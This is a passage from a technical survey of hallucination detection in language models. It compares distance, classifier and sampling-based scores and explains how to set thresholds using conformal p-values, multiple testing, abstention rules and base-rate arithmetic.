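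Difficulty is harder to control for, because it varies even among questions on one subject. Suppose that half the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while it gets only 30% of the others right. A score based only on whether the question is hard would have an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting wrong answers, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Bhatnagar and colleagues' method worked well on trivia using the question alone, so real detectors can come close to this.

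Comparing several answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) sampled extra answers to each question and labelled each answer separately. Adding these to the training data raised one classifier's AUROC on sampled answers from 0.775 to 0.890 for Llama 7B and from 0.680 to 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier may have relied partly on the question before this change, but the improvement could also come from having more training data. The AUROC also appears to combine answers to different questions, so difficulty could still contribute to it.

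*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether distance tracks falsehood. It placed sampled answers in a space where nearby points have similar meanings, and grouped the results by the share of answers that were false. When fewer than half were false, the false answers lay farther from the centre and in sparser regions. When more than three quarters were false, the pattern reversed and the true answers lay farther out, so distance tracked which answers were in the minority rather than which were false.

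### Testing a detector on new data

A detector that recognizes falsehood should keep working when the accompanying features change. Researchers have tested this by changing the topic, the form of the question or answer, or the model that writes the answers.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual units in a network. Across six subject areas, their AUROC averaged 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in the others, and it dropped in every model tested. The units that accompany false answers in one area therefore seem to be of little use for detecting false answers in another.

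Changing the wording around a question can reduce a classifier's performance much less. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. Classifiers trained in one prompt setting and tested in another performed within 5% of those trained in the test setting. The settings triggered the same kind of error in different ways.

A new dataset often differs in subject, answer format and kind of error all at once. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither its own method nor a standard linear classifier transferred reliably, and the paper suggests that differences in answer format and error type are the likely reason. But format can't be the whole explanation, because *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*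 (2025) found nearly random performance on new data even between question-answering tasks with a similar structure.

Some methods lose less performance on new datasets. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how each layer updates the hidden state, kept an AUROC of at least 0.66 on datasets it had not trained on and outperformed SAPLMA on them, though the method's own developers made this comparison. The distance-based regression of Vazhentsev and colleagues also weakened on new datasets.

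Changing the model that writes the answers has little effect on detection. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of five models, then tested each classifier on its model's hidden states as that model processed text that the other models had written. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text.

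*Grounding Probes* uses the same setup to check answers from models whose hidden states are unavailable. It doesn't test whether a classifier trained on one reading model's hidden states works on another's, but predicts that it wouldn't, because the two latent spaces don't share axes.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that a hallucination is an unusual event inside the model that produces it. If a second model can detect the error from the text alone, the hidden states may encode an assessment of the finished answer or a response to its wording, and neither requires the first model to have been in an unusual state while generating the answer.

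### Classifiers and sampled answers

The main alternatives to distance are classifiers trained on hidden states and measures of agreement among sampled answers. SAPLMA, the standard example of such a classifier, uses the hidden state at a single layer. Newer classifiers use more of the network. Suresh and colleagues combine all the layers, while *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) selects the most informative units and layers at the first and last steps of an answer.

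Semantic entropy uses no labels. The model answers a question several times, and a second model groups answers that imply each other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the score is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80. Some versions weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of by how many answers it contains. Like EigenScore, semantic entropy misses a false answer that the model keeps repeating. Adding token probabilities from all the samples doesn't solve this, according to *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026).

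The fairest comparison between distance and a classifier comes from Srey and colleagues, who developed neither method. They found that the classifier, SAPLMA, did slightly better than the regression on distances. Vazhentsev and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests, and the difference is small enough that the choice of datasets could affect which method does better.

Classifiers usually outperform methods that measure agreement among samples when the training and test data are similar. Suresh and colleagues compared a SAPLMA-type classifier with SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether sampled answers contradict one another, and with predictive entropy, which measures uncertainty from output probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for each model's most probable answers, averaged over three datasets.

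| Model | SelfCheckGPT | Predictive entropy | SAPLMA-type classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.544 | 0.786 | 0.858 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.598 | 0.804 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.544 | 0.628 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.561 | 0.697 | 0.665 |

The classifier scored highest on the first four models but below predictive entropy on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the five. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a larger advantage over SelfCheckGPT across twelve models. SAPLMA averaged 0.706 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.539 and 0.557.

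That second study warrants some caution. It gives two values for its text-only control on HaluBench, 0.77 and about 0.50, so it is unclear how much of SAPLMA's 0.879 could come from wording. It also describes RAGTruth as unsolved because SAPLMA and most other detectors performed near chance there, yet *Grounding Probes* reached 0.859 on the same dataset. EigenScore scored 0.50 on four of the six datasets, which may mean the implementation was faulty.

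*The Illusion of Progress* offers a cleaner comparison of methods that use no labels. Scored against the judge's labels and with no example answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral, EigenScore averaged 0.686 and 0.656, and effective rank averaged 0.638 and 0.611. Grouping answers by meaning therefore worked better here than measuring their spread in latent space.

### Labels, cost and access

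Accuracy is only part of the choice, because the methods need different data and different access to the model.

| Method | Labelled answers | Extra work per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from correct answers | enough to remove wrong answers | very little | hidden states |
| Regression on distances | true and false answers | very little | hidden states |
| SAPLMA and similar classifiers | true and false answers | very little | hidden states |
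| EigenScore | none | several more answers | hidden states |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | none | several more answers, comparison of meanings | text only |

Correct answers alone may not be enough to build a reliable detector. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucination from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying a language from examples of its sentences, a classic problem with no general solution. Adding labelled false examples makes reliable detection possible in the paper's theoretical setting. The theorem concerns eventual certainty about whether a language model hallucinates at all, so it doesn't rule out a useful ranking of individual answers. But it is a theoretical reason to expect methods that learn from both correct and false answers to have an advantage.

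Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured about 10 milliseconds per prompt to extract the hidden states and another 111 for SAPLMA, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the language model. Sampling may still take less work for a new task, because it needs no labelled answers. It also works with commercial models that provide only text. A separate reading model, as in *Grounding Probes*, works with those models too, but its classifier needs training on labelled answers.

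### Models and tasks tested

*The Illusion of Progress*, Suresh and colleagues, and Agnimo and colleagues tested models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested models with up to 72 billion, but only ones with public weights and only in English. *Grounding Probes* includes answers from two closed models, but these answers come from RAGTruth, which dates from 2024, so the models are several generations old.

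None of these studies tests a current frontier model or an agent working on a long task. Most of the tasks are short questions, and even the RAGTruth answers that Agnimo and colleagues used average only 194 tokens. An agent can write far more than that during a task, while tool outputs keep changing its context. Its hidden states might move away from a reference set simply because the work has reached a new stage.

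## How is a score turned into a decision?

A deviation score only ranks inputs or answers. Acting on it requires a threshold, which determines how many normal cases the detector flags by mistake and how many errors it misses.

### A threshold from theory or from data

If normal representations were exactly Gaussian, one could calculate the threshold in advance. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, did this for a detector of defects in photographs of manufactured objects. For $d$ features and an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the cut-off for the squared Mahalanobis distance is

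$$t = F_d^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

where $F_d$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. With 512 features and a rate of 5%, this gives the cut-off of 566 from the earlier example.

Real features often have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Müller and Hein compared features with a Gaussian along three directions of the latent space. Extreme values were much more common in SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another ImageNet network, than in a Gaussian. Only the vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance already worked well came close to the Gaussian frequency.

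With many features, even a mild departure can make the cut-off badly wrong. Suppose half the normal points have 20% less variance than $\Sigma$ in every direction, and the other half have 20% more. The overall covariance is still $\Sigma$, but squared distances in the second half average 614, with a standard deviation of 38, so about 90% of them exceed the cut-off of 566, while almost none in the first half do. A cut-off meant to flag 5% of normal points therefore flags about 45%.

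Without the Gaussian assumption, there is only a very weak guarantee. According to *Image Anomalies* (2018), the probability that a squared distance reaches $t$ is at most $d/t$, where $d$ is the number of features, and no better bound holds for every distribution. For 512 features and a cut-off of 566, the bound is 90%. Lowering the bound to 5% would require a cut-off of 10,240, which few unusual inputs would reach.

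A practical way to set the threshold is to score normal examples that were not used to fit the mean and covariance, then choose a quantile of their scores. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compared thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 100% quantiles. Lower quantiles caught more anomalies but passed fewer normal cases, and 90% gave the best balance. The 100% quantile is the highest normal score, so a single odd example can set it.

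A single threshold may also be too crude if normal scores differ between classes. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compared adaptive thresholds with a single threshold based on the pooled scores of all classes. Its abnormal-tissue detector had its lowest miss rate, 0.16%, with the adaptive thresholds.

### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value turns the comparison with held-out scores into a precise guarantee. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the deviation scores of $n$ normal calibration examples and $S$ the score of a new one. The p-value is

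$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}$$

which is the new score's rank, counting from the highest, divided by the number of scores. A small value means that few normal examples scored as high.

The guarantee requires the $n+1$ scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This holds if the calibration examples and the new example are independent draws from the same distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank. Without ties, $p$ is equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1, so

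$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

A detector that flags every example with $p \le \alpha$ therefore flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of normal examples, whatever the score's distribution.

Suppose nine correct answers have scores of 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.2, 5.0 and 7.5, and a new answer scores 5.6. Only one of the nine scores is at least that high, so $p = 2/10 = 0.2$. With nine calibration scores, $p$ can't fall below 0.1. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 of them.

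*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A developer usually has only one such set. With 19 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags anything above the highest score, and the chance that its actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or 14%. With 999 scores, the actual rate is usually within 1.4 percentage points of 5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them can make the detector miss more outliers.

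Calibration controls the rate of false alarms, but how many errors the detector catches depends on how well the score separates correct answers from false ones. If the score were a random number unrelated to the answer, its p-values would still be valid, and a threshold of 0.10 would flag 10% of correct answers and 10% of false ones.

### Combining several scores

No single score works best everywhere, so a developer might want to use several. But flagging an answer whenever any of four p-values is at most 0.10 would raise false alarms on 34% of correct answers if the scores were independent. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) corrects for this with a method first developed for OOD detection.

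They compute one conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort the values from smallest to largest. The method raises an alarm if, for some $j$, the $j$-th smallest value satisfies

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

The sum allows for scores that depend on one another, and $\varepsilon$ leaves a margin for chance variation in the calibration set. With four scores, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. P-values of 0.015, 0.018, 0.2 and 0.6 raise an alarm because the second smallest is below 0.02, even though the smallest is above 0.01. An alarm can therefore come from one very small p-value or from several moderately small ones.

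If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$, where the developer chooses $\delta$. The required size depends on $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $K$, but not on the model or the dataset. Li and colleagues used 5,000 calibration prompts to meet this size requirement for a rate of 10%.

Their four scores measure disagreement among 20 sampled answers and use no hidden states, though the method could combine distance scores in the same way. The scores apply to prompts rather than single answers. A prompt counts as safe if at least 18 of its 20 answers have a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.3 with the reference. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with 1,000 calibration prompts. Alpha semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning in a different way, and the spectral score measures how much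 they split into clusters.

| Score | CoQA, Mistral 7B | CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 52% | 51% | 76% | 81% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56% | 66% | 78% | 87% |
| Spectral score | 61% | 63% | 85% | 86% |
| Similarity of wording | 40% | 68% | 45% | 57% |
| All four combined | 57% | 65% | 82% | 88% |

Across four models and these two datasets, the combination did best in three of eight cases and was within 4.5 points of the best score in the others. It mainly protects against choosing a bad single score. Similarity of wording was the best single score for Llama on CoQA but the worst on TriviaQA. It also caught nothing on two sets of mathematics problems, where the combination caught 86% to 93%, though the spectral score alone did better.

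These experiments don't test the guarantee. Li and colleagues adjusted the multiplier in the formula until the false-alarm rate was 10%, so the results show only how many errors the method catches at that rate. The labels come from ROUGE-L, which can mark long correct answers as wrong.

### Deciding when to abstain

A system can also use calibration to decide when to say "I don't know". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, do this with a score based on how the hidden state changes inside the model. They focus on the MLP, the part of each layer thought to hold most of a model's factual knowledge, and measure three things at every layer:

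- Contribution: how much of the new hidden state comes from the MLP's update.
- Rotation: the angle by which the hidden state turns.
- Alignment: the angles between the hidden state and two average directions, one for correct predictions and one for incorrect ones.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) before the MLP and the update is (0, 2), so the new state is (1, 2). The size of the new state, measured as the sum of its absolute values, is 3. Removing the update would reduce this size by 2, and removing the old state would reduce it by 1, so the MLP's contribution is 2/3. The rotation from the old state to the new one is 63 degrees. The method takes the same kinds of measurement when attention carries information from earlier tokens into the next layer. A model with 32 layers yields 252 numbers per token.

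Xu and colleagues then compute two Mahalanobis distances for each token's list of numbers, one to the lists from correct predictions and one to those from incorrect predictions. Decision trees trained on labelled answers combine these distances with the token's probability to produce a confidence for each token. These confidences give one uncertainty score $U$ per answer.

The abstention rule sorts the scores of $n$ calibration answers and sets $\tau$ at the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest. The model gives its answer if $U \le \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Because the calibration set contains both right and wrong answers, $\alpha$ fixes the share of questions the model declines, not the false-alarm rate. If $c$ calibration answers are correct and at least a share $1-\beta$ of correct answers pass, Bayes' rule gives

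$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose there are about 999 calibration answers, and 60% of them are correct. If the model answers half the questions and 70% of correct answers pass, the bound is 0.70 × 0.60 / 0.501, or about 84%.

This bound is less strict than it appears, because it uses the accuracy in the calibration set, $c/n$, in place of the model's true accuracy. Xu and colleagues calibrate on a tenth of each dataset. For TruthfulQA that is only about 80 questions, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

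The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B. Simple Questions consists of questions about single facts from Wikidata. The token distance is the relative distance of Vazhentsev and colleagues, without their regression.

| Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | Simple Questions | SciQ | GSM8K | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
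| Token distance | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Geometric score | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The geometric score did best on all six datasets, while the token distance was worse than chance on three. With abstention, an average of 75% of the remaining answers were correct, the highest figure among the methods compared. The gains were smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, where the score tied with the best alternative on Natural Questions and led by one point on GSM8K.

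Training the same kind of decision trees on the other scores mostly failed to improve them, so the trees alone don't explain the result. But the comparison doesn't include SAPLMA or any other classifier trained directly on hidden states. Including one would show whether the geometric features add anything beyond supervision.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Most alarms can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 60% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers if 5% or 20% are hallucinations.

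| | 5% hallucinated | 20% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Hallucinations caught | 300 | 1,200 |
| Correct answers flagged | 950 | 800 |
| All alarms | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 24% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are hallucinated | 2.3% | 10% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and its AUROC would be the same. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hallucination by 60/10, or 6, so odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, and odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4.

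Hallucination rates can vary much more than this, from 2.5% for commonsense questions to 93% for scientific ones in *HalluScan* (2026). *HalluScan* chose thresholds on one subject to maximize $F_1$, which here combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. Thresholds from subjects with many hallucinations had an $F_1$ of 0.06 on the commonsense questions. Flagging every answer would score 0.05 there and 0.96 on the scientific questions, so much of the difference in $F_1$ between subjects comes from their hallucination rates.

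A moderately good score can be very useful when errors are common. *SECURE-AI* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to check sounds that a classifier had identified as coughs, of which 59.9% were real coughs. A threshold that kept 90% of the real coughs removed about two thirds of the false ones, which raised the share of real coughs to about 80%. Roughly four in five of the rejected sounds were not coughs.

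A developer can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are wrong. This rate is 76% in the 5% column, even though the false-alarm rate is 10%. For a batch of $m$ answers and a target rate $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, then flags the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ on average, even though the p-values depend on the same calibration set. With a weak detector, however, the procedure may flag very few answers.

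### What to do after an alarm

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs, which in turn depends on what the system does with a flagged answer.

| Action | Cost of flagging a correct answer | Benefit of flagging a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | the user loses a correct answer | the user doesn't see the false answer |
| Retrieve sources | delay, and a risk that a poor source spoils the answer | the system may correct the answer |
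| Human review | a reviewer's time | the reviewer can correct the answer |

In the 5% case, abstaining on every flagged answer would withhold 950 correct answers to stop 300 false ones. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In the 20% case, it is worthwhile if the harm is more than 0.67 times the good.

Having people review flagged answers keeps the correct ones but takes time. At five minutes per answer, reviewers would spend 104 hours on the 1,250 alarms, or 21 minutes per hallucination found. If 20% of all answers were hallucinated, the time per hallucination found would fall to 8 minutes. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology* puts safety first but warns that too many false alarms would make a system impractical for pathologists.

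Retrieval is usually less burdensome than either, so it can justify a lower threshold that catches more errors. It can also reduce reviewers' work. Suppose a search for sources clears 80% of the 950 false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the 300 real errors. Reviewers then have 460 answers to check instead of 1,250, and 59% of those answers are wrong.

None of these actions helps with the 200 hallucinations the detector misses. Users may trust those answers more because they passed a check, and Villani and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on an automated detector can create false confidence.

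### When to set the threshold again

A threshold becomes less reliable the more the cases in use differ from the calibration data. A new model has a different latent space, so the old means and covariances no longer apply and the developer has to refit the whole detector. A new prompt format can change the hidden states and the length and style of the answers, even if the questions stay the same. New users may ask different questions, which can change both the scores of correct answers and the share of false answers.

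*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. It set their thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Calibrating on a sample of only 200 prompts would typically shift the rate by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate closer to 5%.

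A detector trained on labelled answers may need more than a new threshold when it is moved to another model or subject. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of research on hallucination detection, concludes that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector harder to transfer. When only the mix of inputs has changed, the versions of the conformal p-value for covariate shift mentioned in *ConfHit* (2026) may help.

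The alarm rate can show that something has changed, but not what. In the example, it rises from 12.5% to 20% if hallucinations become four times as common, or if they stay at 5% and the false-alarm rate grows from 10% to 17.9%. To find out which happened, someone has to check a sample of recent answers, including some the detector did not flag.
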